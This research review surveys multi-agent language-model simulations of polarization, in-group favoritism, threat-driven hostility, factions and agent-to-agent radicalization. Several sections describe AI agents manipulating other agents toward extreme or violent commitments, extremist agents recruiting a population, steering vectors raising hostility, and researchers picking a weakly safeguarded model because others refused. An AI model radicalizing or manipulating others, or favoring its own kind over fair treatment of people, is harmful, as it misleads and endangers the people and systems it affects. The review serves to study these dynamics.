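The claim that agents split spontaneously rests largely on the networks of Piao and colleagues, in which most agents started neutral or with a mild opinion, chose their own partners and formed two lasting camps. The strongest evidence against it comes from Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, who started all agents at neutral and gave them personas that favored neither side. No group split in 30 rounds, even when the agents could choose whom to listen to.

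The preference for like-minded partners also varies by model. When agents started with different opinions, GPT-4.1 agents clearly preferred to listen to others who shared their views, which kept their opinions further apart. Sonnet 5 agents had a weaker preference. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 agents had no such preference, and their opinions converged.

GPT-4.1 agents had a spread of 0.47 after discussion without group labels and 0.58 after discussion with them. Agents with the same personas had a spread of 0.60 without any discussion, so the labels may only have stopped the agents from moderating one another rather than made them split.

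There are some good arguments that interaction contributes to polarization. In the networks of Piao and colleagues, agents formed two camps when they could choose their partners, but a single camp dominated when they could not. The model and the topic were the same, so neither can explain the difference. Partner choice can also divide agents without them repelling each other, so the finding that they rarely do isn't an objection to this explanation.

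They can also question the evidence for convergence. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* points out that one of the main studies to find convergence used identical agents that met at random, and that the study lists both as limitations. Giving agents different personas isn't necessarily cheating, either. Zhou and colleagues treat varied profiles as a requirement, and found that models acting as auditors often mistook ordinary personality traits for steering.

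These replies support the claim that a network can preserve and organize a disagreement, but they don't explain why so many neutral agents took a side. The prompt included an instruction to decide on a tendency, and GPT-4.1 agents in the electric-car experiment moved apart without hearing from anyone. Running the same simulation without the partners' messages would show how many neutral agents take a side on their own.

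## Do agents form group loyalties and react to threats?

Agents often favor their own group, even when its name means nothing, but most of this favoritism seems to come from copying what they have seen the group do. Agents turn against their group when its members persecute them. When another group attacks, some models become more loyal to their own group and others become less loyal.

### Groups that mean nothing

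In 1971 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues published experiments in which they split schoolboys into groups on a trivial basis, such as a preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy then divided money between two anonymous boys, often one from each group. He could not give himself any money and did not know who else was in his group. Psychologists call this a minimal-group experiment because members share only a group label and have none of the ordinary reasons for loyalty.

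The boys favored their own group anyway, and they often gave up some of its money to stay further ahead of the other. For example, the choices might run from 7 points for the insider and 1 for the outsider, through 13 each, to 19 for the insider and 25 for the outsider. The last option gives both boys the most, but the first puts the insider furthest ahead. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, puts typical human favoritism at about 35% of the amount to be divided, or 3.5 points out of 10.

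Several researchers have repeated the experiment with agents. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave 64 agents payoff tables with 13 options each, in which every gain for one recipient was a loss for the other. The agents chose options that favored their own group. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) reports that Messi Lee also found favoritism when agents divided points once.

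This experiment has two problems when run on models. First, some models refuse to take part. When Bose tried the task on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, refusal was the main result, and because the model refused more often in some conditions than in others, the remaining answers are a biased sample. Second, the experiment is famous, so a model may reproduce behavior described in its training data. Bose found that gpt-oss-120B never followed a false majority in a version of Asch's line test presented as a routine task, but followed it 83% of the time when the prompt named the test.

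### Favoritism without hostility

The boys in Tajfel's experiment never interacted as group members. In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) tested what happens when labeled agents meet repeatedly. Each of twenty agents belonged to one of two groups with the invented names Kappa and Tilon. In each of 500 turns, the program paired an agent with a random partner, and the agent chose to compliment, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticize. The program kept a trust score between 0 and 1 for every pair and showed agents their own scores. The scores rose after friendly acts and fell after hostile ones. Lee ran six small models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

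When agents could see the group labels, all six models treated insiders better than outsiders. The effect was largest for Qwen3. Compliments made up 14.6 percentage points more of its agents' actions toward insiders than toward outsiders, and cooperation made up 15.8 points more. By the end, its agents' trust was 0.10 higher for insiders than for outsiders, compared with 0.01 to 0.05 higher for the other models. When the labels were hidden, the difference was close to zero because the agents couldn't tell who belonged to which group.

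The agents were less friendly to outsiders, but none of the models criticized or gossiped more once the labels were visible. An auditor who counted only hostile acts would therefore have missed the difference.

Lee also tested scarcity, because a classic psychological theory holds that competition for resources makes groups hostile. Agents could cooperate or offer alliances only twice in every ten of their turns. Favoritism did not rise significantly in any model, and in Llama it fell from 0.033 to 0.009. Having fewer ways to favor anyone can't explain Llama's result, because its agents mostly gave compliments, which were unlimited. A better explanation is that the scarcity didn't create a conflict between groups, since each agent had its own limit and neither group gained when the other lost.

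### When the other group is human

Wang and colleagues also ran their experiment with a prompt that described everyone in the other group as human, although no people took part. The favoritism disappeared, and the agents' choices between the groups looked like their choices within a group. Soffer and colleagues found a similar exception for humans in their conformity tests.

The favoritism could return when agents doubted that the others were human, for instance after the researchers added a false belief to an agent's profile or memory. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have learned a norm of treating people fairly, which they apply only when they believe a person is present. That reading is reasonable, but the paper's title slightly overstates it. An agent that mistakes a person for another machine may harm that person without choosing machines over people. The stronger claim would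 hold only if agents favored their own kind even when they knew the others were human, and these agents did not.

### Chen's point-sharing societies

All these results leave open whether the label itself produces the favoritism or whether the agents learn it from one another. Chen designed an experiment to separate the two, using fifteen OpenAI models and later three Claude models. It works as follows:

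1. A program divides eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and reshuffles the names for every new society.
2. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Each agent keeps a log of what it gave, what it received and who belonged to which group.
3. Each agent then makes a series of separate decisions about dividing ten points. The program varies one thing at a time, such as whether the agent sees the log or the labels.

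Favoritism is the points an agent gives the insider minus the points it gives the outsider. Suppose an agent with no log gives 3 points to each when it can't see the labels, but 4 to the insider and 2 to the outsider when it can. Its favoritism rises from 0 to 2, so the label effect is 2 points. If the agent gives 7 and 1 once it also has the log, its favoritism rises from 2 to 6, so the history effect is 4 points.

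Chen used two versions of the decision. In the free version, the agent has to give away all ten points. In the costly version, it can keep as many as it likes. The table shows the results for some of the models.

| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.86 | 1.55 | 4.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
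| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

Twelve of the OpenAI models showed a large label effect when giving was free, with a median of about 6 points. When the models could keep the points instead, that median fell to about 2, but shared history added between 3.5 and 8 points for 11 of the 15 models. Shared history also affected how agents treated strangers. It increased GPT-4.1 mini's preference for a newcomer with its own group's label over one with the other label by about 3.5 points.

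The history effect grew with the number of rounds. GPT-5.6 Terra reached its maximum after two rounds, but several other models were still becoming more partial after ten.

### Does the cost really remove the label effect?

Chen calls the large label effect mostly an artifact of decisions in which the model had nothing to lose, which is partly true. The share of ten-to-nothing splits fell from over half to 25% when the prompt no longer stated that GPT-4.1 mini would receive nothing either way. This suggests that the statement encouraged the model to act out its group membership.

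An agent that keeps some of its points has fewer left to favor anyone with. When GPT-4.1 mini could keep points in this test, it kept about four and gave the insider about 2.6 more than the outsider. The insider therefore got roughly 4.3 of the remaining six points, or 72%, compared with about 81% when the agent could not keep any. The label still affected how this model divided the points, and much of the drop in the insider's lead came from the agent keeping some for itself.

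The same arithmetic can exaggerate the effect of history, because agents became more generous after ten rounds together. They kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points without that history, while most models kept fewer than 3 with it. Suppose an agent first keeps 6 points, gives the insider 3 and gives the outsider 1. If it later keeps nothing but still gives the insider three times as much as the outsider, they receive 7.5 and 2.5. Measured favoritism rises from 2 points to 5, although the agent's relative preference is the same.

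A rise in generosity can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Terra gave every point to its own side when it had a history. The result is weaker for smaller models. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced GPT-4.1 mini's history effect from 3.77 to about zero, while nine stronger models kept an effect of more than 2 points under all four wordings.

The boys in Tajfel's experiment also gave away money they could not keep, so Chen's free version is closer to the original. The costly version tests something different, and the paper has no human results to compare with it.

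### Agents do what they have seen their group do

A history of favoritism might give an agent a lasting attachment to its group, or it might only show the agent how members behave. To test which, Chen replaced the ten real rounds with invented logs. In one log, each group favored itself. In another, everybody split the points equally. In a third, the agent's own group favored the other group. In a further log, each group again favored itself, but the insider the agent would later deal with had always been stingy to it, and the outsider it would deal with had always been generous.

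| Model | Groups favor themselves | Everyone splits equally | Own group favors the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

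In all fifteen OpenAI models, favoritism nearly vanished after the even-handed log, and after the reversed log the models favored the other group. An agent with a fixed attachment to its group should have kept favoring it at least a little. The reversal is also good evidence against the objection that models merely recite Tajfel's result, since that result would not lead an agent to favor the other group.

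The last column covers cases where an individual's record conflicts with the group's. Eleven stronger models rewarded the generous outsider, but the four smallest still favored the stingy insider.

Agents that still favor insiders after the program hides the group labels may just remember which names belonged to which group, rather than have a loyalty that no longer needs a label. Chen also tested this, by giving the two candidates new names and leaving the log unchanged. Favoritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 models when the labels were hidden. When the labels were visible, the new names made no difference on 11 models and little on the rest. An agent thus needs either a familiar name or a label to connect a candidate with what it has seen. Chen presents this as a correction to Lee's reading of such favoritism, although hiding the labels had already removed the favoritism in Lee's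 simulation.

Chen concludes that favoritism in these agents is conformity to observed behavior, which the group label extends to strangers, rather than an acquired identity. The evidence that observed behavior strongly influences the agents is convincing, but "conformity" may be too narrow a word for that influence. In a log where groups favor themselves, insiders have also been generous to the agent, so an agent that favors them could be returning the favor. When Chen later offered agents a free change of group, those that stayed usually gave this kind of reason. Reciprocity can't explain everything, however, because most models also favored insiders after a log that contained only their own past allocations. They had nobody to repay in that case, though they could have been continuing a habit.

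Conformity and identity also overlap in self-categorization theory, which treats conforming to the group as part of human identity. Human identity is thought to include more than conformity, such as caring about the group's standing, but the decisions about points don't measure that.

The label does matter at the start. When agents can give points away without losing any themselves, the label alone makes them favor their own group, and the other agents see this favoritism in their logs. A tendency that each agent brings from training thus becomes a visible custom, which the agents go on to follow even when it loses them points. Slight preferences for a word grew in much the same way in the naming game.

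### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

GPT-6 Astra split the points equally in 590 of 592 decisions in the societies that formed through live play. After reading an invented log in which groups favored themselves, however, it favored its own group as much as many other models did. It showed this bias when the log contained only the other agents' decisions, but hardly at all when the log contained only its own. Astra's fairness in live play was therefore self-reinforcing, because every agent opened with an equal split, saw the others do the same, and continued to split equally.

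A tester who observed only groups of Astra agents would conclude that the model doesn't take sides, but adding a few agents of another kind that do take sides might change that. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly.

Claude Opus 5.5 copied its group when the group favored outsiders, and it rewarded a generous outsider, but it showed little favoritism toward its own group (0.83 points) even after seeing both groups favor themselves. A reluctance to favor its own side seems to limit how far it conforms. None of the other seventeen models showed this pattern, and the Claude results come from only eight societies per condition, so it would be premature to credit any particular kind of training.

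### Attacks from outside and betrayal from within

After ten real rounds, Chen made several versions of every agent's log, each adding five invented rounds. In one version, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group. In another, two members of the agent's own group targeted it personally and the rest went along. In a control version, nothing unusual happened. Agents then divided points and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they identified with each group.

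Persecution by the other group had no general effect on favoritism, which rose by 2.4 points in GPT-4o and fell by 2.0 in GPT-5.1. Many newer models already gave everything to their own group before the persecution, so their favoritism could not have increased. This makes the lack of a general increase weaker evidence that threats don't strengthen favoritism. Still, there is no sign here of the reliable increase in group loyalty that theories of human conflict would predict.

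Astra's stated identification with its own group had plenty of room to change, and it rose by 4.5 points after an attack by the other group. More severe attacks produced larger increases. Astra also changed how it treated peers it knew, but it continued to divide points equally between strangers from the two groups. Chen therefore interprets the change as a reaction against the attackers rather than attachment to its own group.

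Betrayal by the agent's own group had a much clearer effect. Identification with the group turned from strongly positive to negative on all 15 models. On 12 of them, agents also gave far fewer points to members who had not been involved. They mostly kept the points, usually 8 or 9 out of 10, rather than transferring their loyalty to the other group. Agents that had only watched the group betray a fellow member lost about half as much identification as the victim did.

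The agents' mood and identification did not recover on their own in the next three rounds. Chen compared three ways of repairing the damage. The table shows the results for two models fifteen rounds after the persecution ended. Identification is the rating for the agent's own group minus the rating for the other group.

| After the persecution | Identification, GPT-4.1 | Identification, GPT-5.6 Terra | Favoritism in points, GPT-5.6 Terra |
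|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.1 | −1.3 | 2.3 |
| The offenders apologize | −0.9 | −0.1 | 6.1 |
| The offenders return the points | −0.9 | +0.3 | 6.9 |
| The rest of the group reprimands them | +0.3 | +1.6 | 9.3 |

The reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 models. This fits Chen's account, because a reprimand shows the agent what the group as a whole considers normal. On the stronger models, victims still gave offenders almost nothing, whatever the offenders did to make amends.

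### Paying to leave

With only two groups, agents could leave a group under attack only by joining the attackers, and almost none said they would. Chen therefore added a neutral third group. During attacks from outside, agents on GPT-4.1, GPT-6 Astra and several other models still said they would never leave. But when Chen let agents actually move by giving up 3 of their 10 points, every GPT-4.1 and Astra agent did so, as did 30% to 72% of agents on most of the other advanced models. At least 82% of those who left joined the neutral group.

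After their own group betrayed them, at least 92% of agents paid to leave on 14 of the 15 models. On 13 of the models, no agent paid to leave when nothing bad had happened, so having the option to leave doesn't by itself explain these departures.

People whose identity has fused with a group tend to say that they would suffer for it, but these agents would not even pass up a safe chance to leave. It may still be unfair to call them disloyal, because leaving harmed nobody and giving up three points to escape a group that others keep robbing is sensible. What the agents said about their loyalty also did not predict what they did, which is a good reason to distrust questionnaires in this field.

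Agents were more loyal when their group had treated them well. In a version with rich and poor groups, Chen made 2,304 free offers to switch groups. Eight of the fifteen models accepted none, and six others accepted at most 10%. An invitation from the richest other group persuaded nearly all GPT-4o agents but hardly any GPT-5.4 or Terra agents.

Chen then showed the agents a future in which they had moved to the new group, whatever they had chosen. Agents on 14 of the 15 models then favored strangers with the new group's label over strangers with the old one. Some still said they preferred their old group while giving their points to the new one.

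Chen also tested how agents react to a scandal. When a member of their group cheated, agents on all 15 models reported less pride, and on 14 of them nearly all gave up a point to disown the cheater. They treated the other members as before. Chen had predicted that seeing a winning member share a prize with the group would make agents more generous to other members, but it made almost no difference. Chen suggests that agents infer a custom from repeated behavior and not from one act.

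### Agents that are told to feel threatened

The best evidence that threat can make agents hostile comes from *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), which placed 25 agents in a simulated town, divided them into two arbitrary groups and let them plan, move about and talk for three simulated days. In some runs the agents perceived a threat to their safety and resources, in others a threat to their values and traditions, and in others both or neither. A language model then judged which of their actions were hostile to the other group.

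The threat to safety increased hostile acts the most. Its coefficient of 0.33 is on a logarithmic scale, so it corresponds to about 39% more hostile acts per hour if the analysis codes a threat as 0 or 1. The threat to values had about half that coefficient, and it added almost no hostile acts when the agents already faced a threat to safety.

Threat seems to have increased hostility partly by increasing in-group bias. This bias rose under both kinds of threat, lasted from one hour to the next and predicted later hostility. Hateful talk predicted neither more hateful talk nor more hostile acts. If that holds in other settings, violent-sounding conversation between agents is a poor predictor of what they will do next.

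The two experiments manipulated different things, so these results don't necessarily contradict Chen's. Chen's agents read a record of attacks and reacted in their own way. In the town, the program continually inserted statements into each agent's perceptions and memory, for example that the agent strongly felt physically threatened by the other group. In the runs without a threat, it inserted statements that the agent had no such feeling. The experiment therefore compared agents told to feel afraid with agents told not to. It shows that a model can behave with hostility when told that it feels threatened, but the feeling didn't have to come from anything that happened between the agents.

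The choice of model also matters. The researchers ran the town on Mistral Small because it has relatively weak safeguards. In preliminary tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 either produced no hostility or refused. Even with Mistral, hostile acts peaked early and then declined, and they became less frequent after friendly contact with the other group, although the program kept repeating the threat.

Abdurahman and colleagues also found separate patterns of activity inside the model for the two kinds of threat and for hostility. Strengthening the hostility pattern raised the average hostility of the model's replies in new situations from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale. That isn't very surprising, because they had derived the pattern from replies the model gave when told to be hostile. The threat patterns are more informative, because strengthening them made replies somewhat more hostile without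 any mention of a threat in the prompt. In this model, then, the representation of threat has one of the effects that fear has in people.

### How small biases divide a population

*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) studies mathematically how bias in some agents can spread to a whole population. The simulated agents learn opinions from one another and estimate how much to trust each of the others, raising that estimate when they agree and lowering it when they disagree.

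Let h measure how much a listener agrees with a message, with negative values for disagreement. A biased listener replaces it with

h + bκᵣκₑ

where b is the strength of the bias, and κᵣ and κₑ are +1 or −1 depending on the groups of the listener and the speaker. The product is +1 if they belong to the same group and −1 if they don't. Suppose the listener mildly disagrees, with h = −0.3, and b = 0.5. From an insider, the message counts as agreement (+0.2) and trust grows. From an outsider, the same message counts as strong disagreement (−0.8) and trust falls.

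In populations of 100 agents, the result depends on how strongly agents favor their own group and what share of them do. When this bias is weak or rare, the population still splits into two camps, but the camps are unrelated to the groups. With more bias, both trust and opinion follow the group labels. When the bias is very strong, agents trust only their own group, whatever its members think. If the biased agents favor outsiders instead, the population forms no stable camps.

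Language models appear only in two tests of the learning rule, neither of which involved groups. A model changed its opinion in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 measurements, and changed its trust as predicted in 86.0% of 712. The rule also makes a listener move away from the opinions of speakers it distrusts. Most models showed little or no such movement in networks of real agents, so it is unclear whether populations of language models would form the same camps.

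### What labels do to a team

Labels can also divide agents that share a goal. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) formed teams of 9 to 25 agents from up to five families of open models, including Gemma and Qwen. In one game the agents had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes, and in another they had to agree on whom to remove. Each agent voted and sent a message to two others in every round. The whole team succeeded or failed together, so no model family could gain separately from the others.

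When agents could see which model family the others belonged to, they formed factions along those lines in all 24 experiments. They formed none in the 12 experiments without labels. Factions also appeared when the researchers shuffled the family names or replaced them with colors, so the agents were grouping by label rather than by the underlying model. In the two games, teams with labels needed 30% more rounds and 55% more text on average, and they succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 96% for teams without labels.

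Agents may vote this way without any group loyalty. They have to agree on a leader but have no reason to prefer any candidate, and a shared label gives them an obvious way to choose. Each family may therefore settle on one of its own members and then find it hard to reach 75%. An agent also loses nothing by its vote, and Chen found that labels have their largest effect when agents have nothing to lose by their choice.

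Group labels also affect how agents judge answers, not only how they vote and allocate points. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Truth or Tribe* that agents accept wrong answers more readily from peers with similar personas. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model names from the agents but keeping them in the software that assigns the work, so that developers can still use the names to find faults.

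## Can one agent radicalize another, and can a few extremists move a population?

An agent that argues for an extreme position can make another agent's answers more extreme, and in some simulations a few such agents shift a population of a hundred. In the two main experiments, from September and October 2026, the researchers instructed the first agents to be extreme, so the results show how extremism might spread but not how it begins. The most striking result also lacks a comparison group that interacted without extremists, so it is unclear how much of the shift they cause.

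### One agent works on another

Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, paired agents running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. One agent, the target, played one of 3,309 personas, each based on details such as the age, job, religion and politics of a respondent to the 2024 General Social Survey of American adults. The other agent, the influencer, was told to make the target's view on one subject more extreme.

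The two agents first chatted until the influencer had identified a belief that mattered to the target, for example that satisfying jobs make a big difference to well-being. The target also chose the opinion that resonated with it least from a list of ten trivial ones, such as that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. In the 30-turn conversation that followed, the influencer promoted either the important belief (which the researchers call resonance) or the trivial one (persuasion). In two control conditions, it discussed one of these beliefs neutrally.

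Every five turns, the target answered questions about how important the belief was and how warmly it felt toward supporters and opponents. It also said how much money and time it would give to the belief, and whether it would join a protest that might turn violent or go to war for the belief. The program kept these questions and answers out of the conversation transcript.

To compare resonance with persuasion, the researchers calculated a difference in differences for each question:

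Δ = (R − R₀) − (P − P₀)

R is the targets' average answer when the influencer pushes the important belief, and P is their average answer when it pushes the trivial one. R₀ and P₀ are the averages in the matching controls. Suppose targets rate the important belief 4.6 out of 5 after the push and 4.0 in the control, and the trivial belief 2.5 after the push and 2.2 in the control. Then Δ = (4.6 − 4.0) − (2.5 − 2.2) = 0.3, so resonance had the larger effect even after allowing for the important belief's higher starting point.

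Both kinds of influence made the targets' answers more extreme on all six questions, though persuasion raised support for violent protest only slightly and after about ten turns. Δ was positive on every question, meaning that reinforcing an existing belief worked better than promoting a new one. A replication with Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two beliefs differ in subject as well as importance. Work and family give a persona more reason to spend time and money than beaches do, whoever is arguing. A better comparison would use an equally serious subject that the target didn't care about.

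Δ was also positive at the start of the conversation. Seckin and colleagues take this to mean that targets already cared more about the important belief, but subtracting the controls should have removed that difference. The gap widened later, which is better evidence.

### Conviction or compliance?

To test whether a small model playing a character simply goes along with its partner, the researchers asked each target to state a related belief before the conversation, and later asked it the same six questions about that belief. Answers about the related belief became more extreme along with those about the important one, while answers about the trivial belief stayed low and fairly stable.

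This spillover shows that the model doesn't simply drift toward higher numbers on every question, but it may still be going along with the conversation's theme. Some of the related beliefs nearly restate the original. For example, the belief about satisfying jobs was paired with the belief that meaningful work is essential for mental health and happiness, and a transcript full of enthusiasm for good jobs would raise a compliant model's answer to both. The published comparison also shows only the conversations with a push, so it is unclear how far the related belief would have moved in a neutral chat. The target's other important beliefs, on unrelated subjects, would have made a stronger comparison than one it had picked as unimportant.

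Another difficulty is that the influencer's instructions fixed its own answers to several of the questions, including a commitment of $10,000 a month and 80 hours a week. The neutral influencer's instructions set both amounts at zero. If either influencer mentioned its figures, the target could have moved toward them, as agents do in conformity experiments. The measured effect would then combine an increase in one conversation with a decrease in the other.

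Many of the beliefs, such as that spending time outdoors improves well-being, are also too mild for the questions about violence. It would be very strange for a person to become more willing to go to war over that belief, but a model matching the tone of a heated conversation could easily give such an answer. The wording of the war question also changed the results. By the end of the resonance conversations, 6% to 8% of targets were replying that they were an AI and had no feelings, money or time to give. Removing these replies did not change the overall pattern.

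The researchers also compared seven general styles of influence, including flattery, agreement and emotional appeals. All seven made answers more extreme than the control did, but none had the largest effect on every question. Most measures rose quickly and then leveled off or fell, which looks more like adopting a tone than gradual radicalization.

When targets answered the same questions nine times before the influence began, their answers varied only modestly, so the personas had fairly stable views to start with. But the money and time were hypothetical, unlike the points that Chen's agents gave up to leave a group, and no target faced counterarguments afterward. The experiment shows that one agent can change what another says about its commitments, but not that the second agent has become committed.

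### A single zealot in the voter model

Physicists have studied stubborn individuals with much simpler models, in which persuasion is a fixed rule. In the voter model, each person holds one of two opinions, and at every step a random person copies a random neighbor. *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* (Mobilia, 2003) added a "zealot" who keeps returning to a favorite opinion regardless of the neighbors, though they can still sway this person for a while. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) explains that zealots in the voter model originally favored one opinion but were not necessarily fully committed to it. The term here refers only to persistence and doesn't imply the sacrifice or harm usually associated with zealotry.

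If people stand in a line or on a flat grid and start evenly split, one zealot eventually wins over everybody, however large the population. On a line, each halving of the remaining opposition multiplies the elapsed time by about four. On a grid, each halving roughly squares the elapsed time, so the process is extremely slow. In three dimensions, the zealot's influence fades with distance. In one of Mobilia's examples, a person about three steps away ends up sharing the zealot's opinion only 51.7% of the time.

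This is because each opinion can be traced back to the neighbor it came from, then to that neighbor's source, and so on. The path this traces is a random walk. In one or two dimensions, the walk is certain to reach the zealot eventually, but in three it may never do so.

*On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (2007) shows that a small number of zealots on each side is enough to prevent consensus forever.

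### How large must a committed minority be?

Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, used a model in which people can hold two opinions, A and B, at once. Everyone starts with only B except for a committed minority that holds only A and never changes. At each step, a random speaker voices one of its opinions to a listener. A listener who doesn't hold that opinion adds it. If the listener already holds it, both drop the other opinion.

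Someone who believes B becomes undecided after hearing A once, but returns to B if they hear B next. A small minority can't make people hear A often enough to prevent this. When everyone can talk to everyone, the minority must exceed about 9.8% of the population for everyone to adopt A. Just below that threshold, about 65% of the population still holds only B.

The threshold also determines how long the change takes. Above 9.8%, the time grows with the logarithm of the population's size, so going from a thousand people to a million only doubles it. Below the threshold, the time grows exponentially with the population's size, so in a large population the change practically never happens.

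The well-known figure of about 10% is specific to this model. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports estimates from 3.5% to 40%. It also describes an experiment with 194 people in ten groups. After each group had settled on a name for a face, computer programs making up 15% to 35% of the group promoted a new one. The experiment supports a threshold of about 25%. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) found that one committed person could overturn a norm among 327 people in simulations where people also talk in larger groups.

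The size of the minority needed to change a convention varies even more among language-model agents. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) took naming games in which everyone already used the same word and added committed agents, which always used a different one. With enough committed agents, the whole population switched, and it took more of them to displace a word that the model's populations tended to favor. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) report in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* that the necessary share ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model.

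Passaro and colleagues also showed that the committed agents' position in the network matters. They simulated 10,000 agents using the recorded responses of four models. In the network where contacts were most unequally distributed, the median share of committed agents needed was 3% when they had the most contacts, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest contacts.

### Words are easier to overturn than beliefs

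The words in all these naming games are arbitrary, so an agent has little reason to defend one once its partners use another. Agents may resist more when they have to judge whether a claim is true. In Dhayalkar's simulations of eight small models, up to 10% of agents always reported 95% confidence in a claim. They moved the population's average confidence by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their main effect was to prevent agreement, and in simulations of Llama 3.1 8B, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100% to zero.

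Stubborn agents had much more influence in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026). Fifty agents running on Llama 3.2 read one another's opinions and reasons for ten rounds. Up to ten of them stayed at +2 on a scale from −2 to +2, while the ordinary agents started between −1 and +1 and could move one step per round. The table shows how far the ordinary agents moved toward +2 on average. The last row is calculated by assuming that they adopt the average of all fifty opinions in every round.

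| Topic | No extremists | 2 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulating AI for safety | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 1.49 |
| Vaccine mandates | 0.66 | 1.01 | 1.60 | 1.89 |
| Stricter immigration policy | 0.78 | 1.15 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| Climate action | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.51 | 1.92 |
| Plain averaging | 0 | 0.67 | 1.44 | 1.79 |

On three of the four topics, agents moved 0.66 to 0.78 points with no extremists present (first column), about 35% to 41% of the shift with ten. The model's prior leaning probably explains this. The extremists always argued in the direction of that drift, and Berjawi and colleagues suggest repeating the runs with extremists at −2. The effect of adding extremists is clear on AI regulation, where agents barely drifted without them.

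The researchers conclude that conversation amplifies a minority's influence, because the agents moved much further than Friedkin and Johnsen's model predicts. But they set that model so that people give half their weight to their first opinion. Plain averaging comes close to the agents' results, because extremists who never move gradually pull everyone else toward them. The agents could therefore have moved this far without being unusually easy to persuade, as long as they gave no lasting weight to their starting opinions.

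### Five extremists among 104 agents

The largest reported effect comes from EXAM, a simulation framework that Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*. It places 104 agents in a network where each has about six neighbors. In the election scenario, the agents rated six statements from 1 to 7, including ones about their willingness to vote, support an outsider candidate and share unverified claims of fraud. Five agents in random positions were told never to change their view, to give each statement a fixed rating of 1 or 7, and to recruit others.

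The other 99 agents had ordinary personas. In each round, they read what had reached them through the network, rated the statements again and added an entry to a private diary. A run ended when the ratings settled or after five rounds. The table shows how far the ratings moved toward the extremists' answers, averaged over the six questions.

| Model | All agents, after one round | All agents, at the end | Ordinary agents only, at the end |
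|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.85 | 2.78 | 2.72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.84 | 2.89 | 2.83 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.89 | 2.86 | 2.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.53 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Average willingness to vote started at 3.42, and with GPT-5.5 it rose by 2.97 points. Almost all of that rise came from ordinary agents. The five extremists' own ratings of 7, among 104 agents, would have raised the average by only 5/104 × (7 − 3.42) ≈ 0.17 points if nobody else had moved.

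Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents moved almost as far as the others in the first round, then moved most of the way back. None of the agents refused to answer or added disclaimers, so an obvious safety block can't explain the reversal. Writing and rereading the diary may have reminded the Claude agents of their personas, but agents on the other models also kept diaries and stayed near the extreme. A run without diaries would show whether they matter.

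### How much did the extremists cause?

EXAM measures opinion shifts against a single survey taken before any interaction. No group of 104 agents went through the same scenario without extremists. The reported shifts may therefore include the model's own drift and its reaction to the scenario as well as the extremists' influence.

Results from a financial-crisis scenario give strong reason to doubt that the extremists moved the other agents. Ordinary agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash moved by 2.79 points with one extremist, 2.80 with five and 2.76 with ten. Having ten times as many extremists made practically no difference, unlike in the experiment by Berjawi and colleagues. Agents who read about mortgage defaults and hidden bank losses might well decide to withdraw their money without any extremist telling them to.

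Averaging can't explain the result either. The ordinary agents moved about 80% of the way to the extremist's position in five rounds. If they had moved to the whole population's average in every round, one extremist among 104 would have moved them only about 5% of the way.

The way messages spread may also explain this result. By default, the program passes the extremists' narrative from each agent it has reached to that agent's neighbors, apparently whether or not the agent agrees with it. In a well-connected network, one extremist can soon reach everyone, and nine more add little. The extremist's effect would still be real, but the program would have amplified it by making every agent pass the narrative on.

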